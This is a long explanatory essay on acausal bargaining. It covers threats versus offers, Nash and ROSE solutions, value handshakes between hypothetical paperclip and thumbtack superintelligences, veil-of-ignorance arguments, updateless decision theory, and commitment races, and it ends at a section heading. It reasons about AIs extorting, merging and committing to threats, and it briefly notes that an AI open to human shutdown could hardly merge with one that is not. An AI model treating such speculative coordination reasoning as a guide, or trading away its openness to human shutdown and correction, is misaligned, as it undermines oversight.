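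Most people would want Bob to earn something for the loaf and nothing for the weapon, but a rule can't produce that result from the payoffs alone. Treutlein credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out that extortion differs from fair trade only relative to some default outcome. If Bob keeps his loaf by default, he is offering Alice something. If she gets it by default, perhaps because he would gain nothing by throwing it away, he is threatening to waste it unless she pays. Player 2 in Treutlein's example could likewise describe his threat as an offer. If he would normally play Right, giving it up is a favour worth at least six units to player 1, and he could reasonably ask for something in return. Player 1 would reply that a player in that position would not normally play Right.

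In everyday life, property, custom and law usually set the default, which is that the baker owns the bread and people don't shoot each other. Parties who have never met share none of these, so they have to find a default in the structure of the problem.

### Choosing a default for an acausal deal

Alice and Bob's original trade doesn't help us choose between the candidate disagreement points, because the threat point and the selfish optimum are the same in it. When Alice does what is best for herself, she spends nothing on Bob's goals, which is already the worst she can do to him, and the same is true of Bob's choice for Alice.

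To separate them, suppose that Bob can also do something in his part of the world that would cost Alice 5 units and cost him almost nothing. Treutlein's own suggestion for the default is a third candidate. Each party assumes that the others will do whatever is worst for it, but only among actions that are Pareto-optimal for them or for some group they might join. This allows for unhelpful behaviour while leaving out pure threats. With these three defaults, the Nash solution gives the following deals:

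| Default | Without a deal (Alice, Bob) | Deal (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish optimum | 10, 3.16 | 11.3, 3.85 |
| Threat point | 5, 3.16 | 9.1, 4.85 |
| Treutlein's worst case | 10, 3.16 | 11.3, 3.85 |

If bargaining starts from the threat point, Alice ends up with less than the 10 she would have if neither of them had ever thought about trading. She also has to work out everything Bob could do to her, including things he would do only to influence her. If they list his options differently, they will compute different deals. And if Bob infers that Alice would never give in, the threat gains him nothing. Bob might try to commit to carrying it out before Alice commits to refusing, which turns their problem into a race.

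The selfish optimum is easier to identify. Treutlein shows that when payoffs are sums of what each party separately contributes, it is the only equilibrium, apart from ties between actions that a party values equally. Each party can find its own part without considering the others. The main weakness is that, with three or more parties, a subgroup may do better by making its own deal and leaving the rest worse off than at the selfish optimum. Treutlein's worst case allows for this, and it is the same as the selfish optimum when there are only two parties and no ties.

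But if harming Alice left Bob's own payoff unchanged, the harm would count as Pareto-optimal for him acting alone, and Treutlein's default would include it. If harming her lowered his payoff even slightly, the default would exclude the harm, and Alice's default payoff would rise from 5 to 10.

Bob's tastes can have a similar effect. If he came to enjoy harming Alice even slightly, the harm would become part of his selfish optimum, and under both remaining defaults he would get something in return for giving it up. A reader of Diffractor's post raised this as an argument against selfish defaults, because agents would have a reason to change their own preferences before bargaining. The reader didn't consider the argument very strong, since agents might also gain by misrepresenting their preferences under the CoCo value.

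The ROSE value handles both problems better, because it changes only slightly when payoffs change slightly. If we apply it to the choices Alice and Bob make in their own parts of the world, each receives just enough to make up for what they sacrifice. They each spend about 2.22 units on Bob's goals, which gives Alice about 10.6 and Bob about 4.22. Alice gives up 2.22 of her own units in her part and Bob gives up 1.05 of his in his part, and these amounts are worth the same at the frontier's exchange rate. Giving Bob the power to harm Alice doesn't change the deal, and if he slightly enjoyed using it, the deal would shift only slightly in his favor.

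But that result assumes that Bob would harm Alice whatever she did. With an acausal threat, he would normally harm her only if he inferred that she would not pay. Such a conditional threat can still be profitable under the ROSE value.

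## The value handshake: merging two utility functions

A value handshake is an agreement by which two agents both pursue one merged utility function. LessWrong, a discussion site, explains it with a story by the blogger Scott Alexander about two superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human. Humans have built one that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have built one that wants thumbtacks. When they meet, both can work out that the paperclip AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. A war would use up resources, could leave the winner too weak to resist a third party, and might drive the loser to destroy everything. The two AIs could avoid war by taking half the universe each. Alexander thinks they would do better to replace themselves with a "child" that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

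In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) suggested that AIs that want to cooperate face a choice like that of two companies deciding whether to trade or merge. Companies that trade have to haggle, enforce contracts and put up with the other side hiding information. A merger avoids some of this, but the managers of the new company may not do what its owners want. Two AIs could build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, check its design once, and hand everything over to it.

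A merged agent can also use resources better than two AIs that divide them. Suppose our galaxy has enough material for 10 trillion paperclips or 4 trillion thumbtacks, and Andromeda has enough for 4 trillion paperclips or 10 trillion thumbtacks. If each AI took half of each galaxy, they would make 7 trillion of each product. A merged agent that gives each paperclip a weight of 0.6 and each thumbtack a weight of 0.4 would make only paperclips in our galaxy and only thumbtacks in Andromeda, for 10 trillion of each. Both AIs prefer this to a war, from which they could expect at most 8.4 trillion paperclips and 5.6 trillion thumbtacks.

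### Why the child adds up its parents' values

The case for a weighted sum comes from welfare economics. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem about groups that also applies to a merged agent. The theorem assumes that the original agents and the merged agent all maximise expected utility, and that the merged agent likes one lottery at least as much as another whenever all the original agents do. The merged agent's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the original agents' utility functions, with no negative weights.

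To see why, suppose that both parents are indifferent between two lotteries. The child has to like each at least as much as the other, so it is indifferent too. Its utility can therefore depend only on how much utility each parent gets. For parents and child alike, the expected utility of a coin toss between two outcomes is halfway between the utilities of those outcomes. For this kind of averaging to hold for every lottery, the child's utility must be a constant plus a fixed multiple of each parent's utility. Neither multiple can be negative, because the child could then prefer an outcome that was worse for one parent and no better for the other.

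Oesterheld notes in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) that Harsanyi's proof contains an error, but others have since published correct proofs.

The theorem rules out a child that multiplies its parents' utilities instead of adding them. If each parent's utility is its share of the resources, an even split gives each parent 0.5, and a coin toss for everything gives each parent 0.5 on average. But the product is 0.25 after the split and 0 after either result of the toss, so the child would prefer the split even though both parents are indifferent. The parents can still use the Nash product to choose a deal, as long as the child they build to carry it out maximises a sum.

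Harsanyi claimed that his theorem gave utilitarianism a new foundation. Amartya Sen objected that it was hardly relevant to social ethics, as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount. Two AIs that only want a workable deal needn't settle this, because they use the sum to make decisions, not to measure anyone's welfare. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, which is a bigger problem for them. It even allows a child that gives one parent a weight of zero.

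### When each party acts in its own place

Harsanyi's theorem is about one agent that serves several parties. Treutlein proves a related result for parties who each act in their own part of the universe, where each party's payoff is the sum of what all the parties contribute to it. If they all maximise the same weighted sum of their payoffs, with positive weights, the outcome is Pareto optimal. It is not Pareto optimal if any two use different weights, at least when the frontier of what each party can bring about is smooth.

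Suppose the paperclip AI stays in our galaxy and the thumbtack AI stays in Andromeda, each with one unit of resources. From each galaxy, an AI gets √*x* utility if *x* units go to its goal. If each AI ignores the other's goal, both get 1. If both give the two goals equal weight, they divide each galaxy evenly and both get 1.41. But if each gives its own goal twice as much weight, it keeps four-fifths of its galaxy for that goal, and both get only 1.34. Moving slightly more of our galaxy to thumbtacks would then give the thumbtack AI about two units of utility for each unit the paperclip AI lost. Moving slightly more of Andromeda to paperclips would help the paperclip AI at the same rate, so both AIs would gain if each gave up slightly more.

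Oesterheld had already argued against favouring one's own values in this way, saying that parties who did so could always gain by trading again, but he had no formal proof. Treutlein's theorem provides one for the smooth case. The bias does fairly little harm in this example, though, since the AIs still get more than four-fifths of the possible gains.

Every outcome on the frontier maximises some weighted sum, so the parties can't use this result to choose a deal until they agree on the weights.

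### What "in proportion to strength" would mean

Alexander proposes weighting the parents' values "in proportion to their strength". To test this, suppose all resources are equally good for making paperclips and thumbtacks, and each AI values having all of them at 1 and having none at 0. If we ignore what a war would destroy, fighting is worth 0.6 to the paperclip AI and 0.4 to the thumbtack AI.

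The rule fails if utility is proportional to resources. When a share *x* goes to paperclips, the child's utility is 0.6*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*), which is highest when *x* is 1, so the child makes only paperclips. The thumbtack AI would have done better to fight. Any other weights that favour paperclips have the same effect, while equal weights leave the child indifferent between all splits. No pair of weights makes it choose 60–40. The parents could order it to divide the resources that way, but that would be an ordinary treaty.

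Oesterheld finds the same difficulty with three players who share strawberry and vanilla cake and whose utilities are proportional to the amounts they get. A weighted sum gives each flavour to whoever has the highest weighted utility for it, so at least one player gets no cake unless there is a tie. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studies two parties who build a machine to act for both of them, and suggests changing their utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves and each deal on it has its own weights.

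The rule does better if the AIs have diminishing returns. Suppose that a share *x* of the resources is worth √*x*. With weights *w* and 1 − *w*, the child divides the resources in the ratio *w*² to (1 − *w*)², so weights of 0.6 and 0.4 lead to a split of about 69 to 31. Both AIs prefer this to war:

| Arrangement | Resources (paperclips, thumbtacks) | Utility (paperclip AI, thumbtack AI) |
|---|---|---|
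| War | Everything to the winner | 0.60, 0.40 |
| Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | 69%, 31% | 0.83, 0.55 |
| Nash solution, measured from war | 61%, 39% | 0.78, 0.63 |
| Weights of 0.6 and 0.4, after doubling the thumbtack AI's numbers | 36%, 64% | 0.60, 0.80 (in the original units) |

The Nash solution maximises (√*x* − 0.6)(√(1 − *x*) − 0.4), which gives the weaker side more. To carry it out, the child would need weights of about 0.56 and 0.44. These weights come from the deal, and nobody could have worked them out from the odds of winning alone.

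Doubling the thumbtack AI's utilities is only a change of units, but it moves the split from 69–31 to 36–64 if the weights stay the same. The stronger AI then gets exactly what it could expect from war. So "in proportion to strength" doesn't determine a split until the parties have also agreed on units.

### Setting the weights by normalisation

One way to fix the units is range normalisation, which sets each party's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1, as in the war example. With equal weights and square-root utilities, the child divides everything evenly, which is worth 0.71 to each AI. But if the paperclip AI had an 80 per cent chance of winning the war, it would refuse. In Oesterheld's example of a millionaire and a beggar, equal weights would make the millionaire spend half her money on the beggar's wishes and get little in return.

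Range normalisation can favour one party even when both have equal resources. Oesterheld describes one agent who cares almost entirely about a rarely attainable state, and another who sorts all states into good and bad. Most decisions change the first agent's utility by a tiny fraction but can move the second agent's from 0 to 1. Maximising the sum therefore nearly always favours the second agent.

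Variance normalisation addresses this by taking into account how much a party's utility varies across all outcomes, not just the extremes. It rescales the utility functions to have the same variance, then adds them. Oesterheld thought this was a promising way to set the weights. Treutlein reports a supporting argument by William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord (2020), who treat each utility function as a vote on what a group should do. Under strong assumptions about how little anyone knows in advance, equal variances give every voter the same chance of changing the result.

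But equal voting power doesn't guarantee that everyone gains. In Treutlein's counterexample, player 1 can help player 2, which lowers his own utility by 1 and raises hers by 3. Player 2 can harm player 1, which lowers her own utility by 1 and his by 3.

| What they do | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 helps | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Player 2 does harm | −3 | −1 | −4 |
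| Both | −4 | 2 | −2 |

If the four outcomes count equally, the two players' utilities have the same variance, so normalising doesn't change how they compare. The sum is highest when player 1 helps, which leaves him worse off than he would be without a compromise.

The example is less damaging than it looks, because player 1 already gets his best possible outcome when neither acts. A supporter of variance normalisation could reply that the method is only for cases in which everyone can gain.

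The method can fail in those cases too. Suppose two parties get (0, 0) without a deal and could also reach (1, 1) or (−1, 6). Variance normalisation picks (1, 1), which benefits both. Adding a fourth outcome, (−4, 0), which neither party would choose, makes the first party's utility vary more, so the method reduces that party's weight and picks (−1, 6). The first party is then worse off than without a deal, although (1, 1) is still available. To use the method safely, two parties who can't communicate would have to make the same list of outcomes, including those neither would choose.

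Treutlein concludes that parties should choose a deal on the frontier directly, using something like the Nash solution, and work out the weights from it. Where the frontier is smooth, each deal has only one set of weights, apart from multiplying them all by the same number. Oesterheld would instead look for weights that give everyone the same gain from the compromise. He admits that this still compares utilities across parties, but a mistake in the comparison would only make the gains unequal, whereas a mistake in normalising can leave someone with a loss. He also leaves open which baseline to measure the gains from, and whether values that more agents share should count for more.

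### When the parents disagree about the facts

Alexander's AIs agree on the odds of each winning a war. If each instead thought it had a 60 per cent chance, each would demand at least 0.6 of the value of winning. If utility were proportional to resources, a deal could give both that much only if a war would destroy more than a sixth of the resources. With diminishing returns, a deal is easier to reach, because 36 per cent of the resources is worth 0.6 as much as all of them.

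Different beliefs also change how the child should behave after the deal. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green. They know they disagree, and neither wants to revise their opinion.

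If the robot gives their utilities fixed and equal weights, it cuts the cake in half, and each of them gets 20. If it instead gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this to an equal split, and Critch proves that no fixed weights can do as well for both of them. With fixed weights, anyone whose weight is more than two-thirds always gets the whole cake.

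Under Critch's theorem, the robot must judge how well an action serves each party using that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to everything the robot has observed so far. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 27 to the robot, compared with 20 for an equal split. When the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's sum.

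Dai's 2008 proposal instead averages the parties' beliefs and their utilities separately, and has the merged agent use both averages. With equal weights, the robot would treat red and green as equally likely and would cut the cake in half whichever it saw, so Alice and Bob would each expect 20 instead of 27.

Small differences in belief can eventually have large effects. Suppose twenty events happen, and Alice had given each a 60 per cent chance while Bob had given each 50 per cent. If they started with equal weights, Alice's weight is now about 38 times Bob's. Bob accepted this arrangement because he expected to be the better predictor.

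The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights either. Critch points out that a machine that ignores player 2 can still be Pareto optimal, and that a party might exaggerate what it would get without a deal in order to win a higher weight.

### Merging without contact

In Alexander's story the AIs meet, but his post is about cooperation between universes. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed* quotes the suggestion that intelligent agents in all possible worlds should adopt one compromise set of preferences. Agents who never meet can't build a successor together, so each would have to adopt the merged utility function on its own. Dai considered a similar approach for minds that can't merge, in which they could all change their own goals, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so. But the last two groups to merge would have no third party left. Agents in separate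 universes never have one, so they have to infer what the others have done.

Each agent must also be free to change its goals. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it could hardly merge with one that doesn't.

Oesterheld shows that if the payoffs are sums of what each party contributes, the merged utility function is also such a sum. Each agent can then maximise its own part without knowing what the others are doing. This fails for goals that depend on the universe as a whole. Suppose the merged function assigns value to having one proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, but no extra value to a second. The agents can work out from it that someone should look for a proof, but not who, so all of them may devote resources to the search, or none may.

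Strength is also harder to define for parties who could never fight. In Treutlein's example of a trade, Alice has twice Bob's resources, so they might weight their utilities two to one in her favor. Each would then spend only an eighth of a unit on Bob's goals. Alice would get 14.75 and Bob would get 1, less than the 3.16 he could get by ignoring her. The Nash solution implies weights of about 0.34 for Alice and 0.66 for Bob, which is nearly the reverse. Doubling the scale of Bob's utility function would make the weights nearly equal without changing the deal, so agents would do better to guess the deal than to guess each other's weights.

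The two AIs may not need to guess the weights exactly. Suppose each divides its own galaxy, with square-root utilities, and one uses weights of 0.6 and 0.4 while the other uses 0.56 and 0.44. Using the same weights could raise both payoffs, but by less than 0.1 per cent. In the example where each galaxy suits a different product, any weight for paperclips between about 0.29 and 0.71 leads to the same result. The exact weights matter much more when utility is proportional to resources and the galaxies are alike, because changing a weight from 0.49 to 0.51 then changes who gets everything.

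Differences in belief are harder to handle without contact. Alice and Bob's robot knows what both of them predicted and makes all the decisions. Separate agents could each adjust the weights according to what they see locally, but they would have to start from the same weights and know what the other would have predicted. Each would also have to accept losing when the other predicted better. Critch's robot gives Alice the cake if it sees that the cake is red, whatever Bob wants by then. Without the robot, Bob would have to give up a red cake himself, because of a bet that he and Alice never made.

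## A deal made before learning who you are: the veil of ignorance

Bob would have a reason to give up the red cake if he kept to the bargain he would have made before anyone saw its colour. For a simpler example, suppose a fair coin gives either A or B control of 100 units of some resource, and each values *x* units at √*x*. All 100 units are worth 10, and 50 units are worth about 7.07. If the winner keeps everything, each can expect 5 before the toss. If the winner shares equally, each gets 7.07 however the coin lands, which is 41 per cent more. Both would therefore agree in advance to share. But once A has won, sharing lowers his utility by almost 3, and B has nothing to give him in return.

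An updateless agent would judge the matter as if the coin were still in the air. That isn't enough to make him share, as his expected payoffs before the toss show (A's first):

| | B would share if he won | B would keep everything |
|---|---|---|
| **A would share if he won** | 7.07, 7.07 | 3.54, 8.54 |
| **A would keep everything** | 8.54, 3.54 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B's policy is, A does better by keeping everything, unless B's policy depends on A's. It might, if B can predict A or if the two reason alike. But even then, if A wins and takes the result of the toss into account, he has no reason to share, because what B would have done no longer affects him. The bargain therefore needs both updatelessness and some link between the two policies.

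### Paying after the coin has landed

In counterfactual mugging, the puzzle described in the first section, the same agent could face either result of a coin toss. A predictor asks the agent for $100 after one result, and after the other it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid. A policy of paying therefore gains $4,950 on average. Nesov (2009) notes in *Counterfactual Mugging* that someone who knew about the offer in advance could sign a contract to lose $1,000 if he refused to pay. The agent in the puzzle hears of the offer only after the toss, which is too late for a contract to help.

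A symmetrical version makes a stronger case for paying. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the opposite result. Whichever way it lands, people who pay end up $9,900 richer and people who refuse get nothing. It is hard to call refusing rational when it always leaves the agent poorer than paying would. In Nesov's version, though, someone who pays ends up $100 poorer, and can justify paying only by what he would have won if the coin had landed the other way.

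Refusing to pay can also be consistent, if the agent follows what philosophers call sophisticated choice. A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will later want and plans around it. He knows he would refuse, so he never plans to pay and never breaks a plan. This idea came up in the discussion of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), where one reply was that if he could change his way of deciding before the toss, he would make himself someone who pays.

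A reader of Nesov's post raised a different objection: the agent might instead meet a second, equally reliable predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the first. If the agent meets this second predictor with probability *p* and Nesov's predictor otherwise, a policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − *p*) and refusing is worth 10,000*p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below about one-third. Defenders of paying answered that the second predictor is far-fetched once you have met the first. But an updateless agent isn't supposed to change its odds because of whom it has met, so whether it should pay depends on its prior, the probabilities it had before it observed anything.

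### Not knowing whether you are A or B

Before the toss, A knows who he is and what he wants. Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both proposed a thicker veil, which hides this too. In 1953 Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who has the same chance of being each person in a society. If this observer maximises his expected utility, he also maximises the society's average utility. (Harsanyi's later theorem about weighted sums, in the previous section, needs no veil.) Rawls thought that people behind such a veil shouldn't rely on odds at all, and concluded that they would give absolute priority to whoever ends up worst off.

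In the 100-unit problem, every deal on the frontier has an average of 50, so Harsanyi's observer is indifferent between (50, 50) and (100, 0). Rawls's principle, which makes the worse-off party as well off as possible, picks (50, 50). If we double B's numbers, (50, 50) becomes (50, 100). B still can't get more than that, so this deal now has the highest average, 75, and the observer picks it. Rawls's principle now picks the deal that was (66.7, 33.3) in the original units, because it gives both parties 66.7. These results match those of the largest-sum and equal-gains rules, and for the same reason. The veil gives A and B a reason to count each other's interests equally, but no conversion rate between their utilities. Rawls compared people's shares of goods such as income and liberty. That avoids the problem for people who all want such goods, but not for a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI.

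*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, by Buchak, has as its epigraph Harsanyi's remark that the usefulness of the veil depends on "its being combined with a satisfactory decision rule". Buchak argues that people behind the veil should be cautious about risk, so that the interests of the worse off get more weight, but not all of it. Suppose a rule gives weight *w* to the worse-off party's utility and 1 − *w* to the better-off party's. In the 100-unit problem with B's numbers doubled, this rule agrees with Rawls if *w* is more than two-thirds and with Harsanyi if *w* is between one-half and two-thirds.

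Nebel objects in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* that Buchak's approach can recommend one choice even when all the rational individuals concerned prefer another. This is a serious defect in a rule for making deals, since parties who all prefer something else have no reason to follow it. Stefánsson (2019) raises the possibility that people behind the veil might dislike ambiguity, meaning gambles whose odds they don't know, which would support a form of egalitarianism unlike any of the other three views. Two parties behind the same veil could therefore still disagree about the terms because they disagree about how to choose under uncertainty.

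### Geometric rationality

In 2022 Scott Garrabrant proposed a decision rule for the veil that leads to the Nash product. First work out the expected utility of each person you might turn out to be, then take the logarithm of each, and maximise the average of the logarithms. With an equal chance of being A or B, whose expected utilities are *a* and *b*, the average is

½ log *a* + ½ log *b* = ½ log(*ab*),

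which is highest where the product *ab* is highest. Garrabrant's description of Nash bargaining, quoted in *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, is "geometrically maximizing expected utility with respect to your uncertainty about your identity". The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. Multiplying B's utilities by ten only adds a constant to the logarithm, so the parties don't need a conversion rate.

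Garrabrant also uses the Nash solution to reconcile Harsanyi with Rawls. The section on team reasoning ended with three deals that Bill and Jack could match on, which gave them (10, 8), (6, 11) and (1, 14). The first has the largest product, so it is the Nash solution. If we choose units in which it is worth 1 to each man, the other two become (0.6, 1.375) and (0.1, 1.75). The first deal now has both the largest total and the largest minimum, so someone who maximises the average and someone who cares only about the worse-off man would agree on it. When the parties can also use lotteries, Nash's proof guarantees that such units exist, because it shows that no feasible outcome adds up to more than 2 when the Nash solution is worth 1 to each party.

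The result is elegant, but the agreement comes from choosing the units after finding the Nash solution. Someone who began with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have no reason to choose those units. Garrabrant's rule also requires a zero point for each person's utility and the odds of being each person. The parties therefore still have to identify a disagreement point. The odds also affect the outcome. If the chance of being A is two-thirds instead of one-half, the answer to the 100-unit problem moves from (50, 50) to (66.7, 33.3).

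The rule also treats not knowing who you are differently from not knowing how a coin will land. Suppose A and B each value a resource in proportion to their share of it. Tossing a coin for all of it gives each of them half on average, so before the toss the rule ranks this equally with an even split. After the toss, one of them has everything, so the product is zero and the rule favours an even split. Anyone who uses the rule has to keep to the ranking from before the toss, so they must already be updateless to some extent. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* raises a more basic question for anyone designing an artificial agent: why should an agent that knows who it is care about who it might have been?

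### How quickly the gains shrink

Treutlein's model shows how much the outcome depends on whether agents update. A very large number of agents live in separate universes, each with one unit of resources. They are of two types, equally common on average. Spending *x* units on a type's goals produces √*x* utility for every agent of that type. There are so many agents that each one's own spending barely affects its total utility, so its expected utility depends almost entirely on what it expects the others to do.

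Suppose an agent thinks every other agent has probability *p* of sharing its type and *q* = 1 − *p* of belonging to the other type. If everyone is selfish, its payoff is *p* (leaving out the number of agents, which multiplies every payoff equally). If everyone instead spends a share *x* on their own type's goals and the rest on the other's, its payoff is *p*√*x* + *q*√(1 − *x*). This is highest when *x* is *p*²/(*p*² + *q*²), which gives a relative gain over selfishness of √(*p*² + *q*²)/*p* − 1. By symmetry, this split is also the Nash solution.

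| Probability of the other type (*q*) | Resources spent on the other type | Gain, square-root utility | Gain, logarithmic utility, 100 units | Gain, logarithmic utility, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

Stuart Armstrong named this rapid fall the "double decrease". When a trading partner becomes less likely to exist, its help counts for less, which gives each side a reason to offer less. In his example, the utility an agent loses per further unit of help equals the amount it has already given. Each of two agents helps the other until this loss per unit reaches *q*, the probability that the other exists. Each then provides *q* units of utility, loses *q*²/2 of its own, and expects to receive *q* × *q* in return, for a net gain of *q*²/2. Halving the probability cuts the gain to a quarter.

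The last two columns of the table use logarithmic utility, where each doubling of resources adds the same amount. Treutlein connects this case with Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which reaching a deal at all matters far more than getting a larger share of it. The best share to spend on the other type is now *q*. A tenth of a billion units gives the other type eight-ninths of the utility that the whole billion would. Offering less therefore reduces the other side's utility only slightly, and the gains fall much more slowly. How bad the double decrease is depends on how quickly returns diminish, which the parties may not know about each other.

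An agent can end up at *q* = 1/4 just by learning its own type. If types tend to cluster, being of one type is evidence that most others are of that type too. Before updating on this evidence, the agent would expect a 41 per cent gain from everyone splitting their resources evenly. Afterwards it values the even split at about 0.71 and selfishness at 0.75, so the split looks like a loss of 6 per cent. It can still make the smaller trade in the table, in which each agent gives up a tenth of its resources.

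Harsanyi's observer would also choose that smaller trade. He averages over individuals, and when one type is common, more individuals care about its goals. Whichever type he turns out to be, he expects three-quarters of the others to be like him. An updateless agent that keeps its own values but ignores what its type indicates about everyone else is behind a different veil, and would choose the even split.

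### Which veil?

A veil that hides one's identity can also give weight to agents who have nothing to offer. Suppose 99.99 per cent of agents want paperclips, but they are locked in a box and can't affect anything outside it. An observer who might be any agent would devote nearly everything to paperclips. An agent who knows he is outside the box, and that nobody inside could ever have been in his position, has no trade to make with them.

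The prior also affects the terms. In a bargain between types, Treutlein weights each type's gain in the Nash product by its prior probability, as Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten did in 1972. One advantage is that the deal stays the same if we split one type into two identical ones. Suppose three-quarters of agents are one type and everyone knows it. With prior weights, the common type's payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.92 and the rare type's from 0.25 to 0.39. With equal weights, they would get about 0.88 and 0.48. Two agents with different priors would calculate different weights and prepare for different deals. Treutlein assumes a common prior, and warns that dropping this assumption could reduce the gains further or "completely break the analysis".

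The parties can disagree somewhat about the odds and still agree to share. In the coin-toss bargain, sharing equally beats keeping everything for anyone who gives himself less than a 71 per cent chance of winning. A and B would therefore both share if each put his own chance at 60 per cent, but not if each put it at 75 per cent. Both must also judge the deal by what they believed before learning who won. If only A does this, B would keep everything if he won, and once A infers this, he has no reason to share either.

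Agents with limited minds may also settle on a policy without having thought of an important possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), suggest that such an agent should work out what prior it ought to have had, given everything it can now conceive of, and follow the policy that this prior recommends. Suppose A wins the toss and only then realises that the coin might have had heads, his side, on both faces. He should ask how likely he ought to have thought this before the toss, not how likely it is now that he has won, as he would in ordinary updating. If the answer is more than about 41 per cent, his prior chance of winning was above 71 per cent, and he can keep everything.

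This discovery looks convenient for the winner. But if A should have considered a coin with two heads, he should presumably also have considered one with two tails. If he gives them the same probability, his chance of winning goes back to one-half and he has to share. Macé and colleagues leave open how to set the revised prior. One popular rule keeps the ratio between the probabilities of two old hypotheses the same when a new one comes to mind. That rule would keep heads and tails equally likely after A thinks of the two-headed coin, even though that coin favours heads. Anna Mahtani argued in 2021, as did Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, that the rule fails in general because a new hypothesis can be relevant to the comparison between old ones.

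An agent that reconsiders in this way can also be manipulated. In Macé and colleagues' example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor. She plans never to swerve, expecting him to foresee this and give way. When he drives on, she realises that some drivers never give way. She loses 1 by swerving and 10 by crashing, so she should swerve if she ought to have given such drivers a prior probability above one in ten. But an ordinary predictor who knows she would reason this way can drive on to make her swerve. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both best by the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation, and they would accept the exploitation.

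The alternative, never revising the prior, also has drawbacks. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) starts from a counterfactual mugging that repeats on a single coin toss. By the odds before the toss, each new demand for $100 is worth accepting, so an agent that keeps to those odds goes on paying, however long ago it saw the coin land.

Soto doubts that any rule will tell every agent when to stop updating. Letting an action depend on new information helps an agent respond to its circumstances, but it can also let others exploit it. How an agent weighs that benefit against that risk depends on its prior, and it must decide before it has learned enough to judge whether its prior was good. Agents with different priors may therefore adopt incompatible policies. Soto thinks there is a less than 50 per cent chance that most superintelligences could step behind roughly the same veil.

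Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory, replied that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still react as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but answered that past selves with different beliefs want different reactions. He also rejected the idea that more intelligent agents will find it easier to coordinate. As a machine gets better at Go, it beats humans more easily but not copies of itself, and he thinks bargaining is more like playing against a copy. Better reasoning helps both sides find ways to cooperate, but also ways to take more for themselves.

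Another reader suggested that the natural line is for an agent to update on the results of its own calculations but not on what it observes. If this distinction is as clear as it sounds, two strangers could both arrive at it, and it could serve as a focal point for choosing a veil. In the coin-toss bargain, both would ignore the result of the toss but use everything they had worked out about each other. Soto questioned whether the distinction is sharp, though he thought agents might end up classifying most cases alike. He was more worried that some agents would see an advantage in ignoring certain calculations too, and would commit themselves before their beliefs had time to converge.

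## Chicken with binding commitments: commitment races and logical time

A small game shows what there is to gain by committing early. A and B can share 100 units. Before they divide them, each can bind himself to take 80, and neither can see whether the other has done so. If neither commits, they take 50 each. If only one commits, he takes 80 and the other settles for 20, which is better than nothing. If both commit, their demands don't fit together and both get nothing. A's payoff comes first:

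| | B commits to 80 | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits to 80** | 0, 0 | 80, 20 |
| **A holds back** | 20, 80 | 50, 50 |

This is a version of Chicken, where committing corresponds to driving straight on. If A thinks B will commit with probability *p*, committing is worth 80(1 − *p*) to A and holding back is worth 50(1 − *p*) + 20*p*. Committing is better when *p* is below 60 per cent. So if each party expects the other to hold back, both will commit and get nothing.

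The game has two equilibria in which one party commits and the other gives way, but parties who can't communicate can't tell which of them should commit. In the only equilibrium that treats them alike, each commits with probability 0.6. Both then commit 36 per cent of the time, and each expects 32 units, compared with 50 if neither could commit.

Larger demands make this worse. If the only possible commitment is to some demand *D* above 50, committing is better when *p* is less than (*D* − 50)/50, and each party expects *D*(100 − *D*)/50 in the symmetric equilibrium:

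| Demand | Committing pays if the other's chance of committing is below | Chance that both commit | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 80 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 95 | 90% | 81% | 9.5 |

A party facing a demand of 95 has only 5 units to lose by committing too, so collisions become very common.

Similar parties have more reason to hold back. If A and B always make the same choice, and both know it, they can only get 50 each or nothing, so both hold back. If A merely treats his own choice as evidence about B's, he should still hold back as long as he thinks there is more than about a 55 per cent chance that B will choose as he does. The risk that both get nothing is greatest when the parties have little reason to expect to choose alike.

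### From binding oneself to racing

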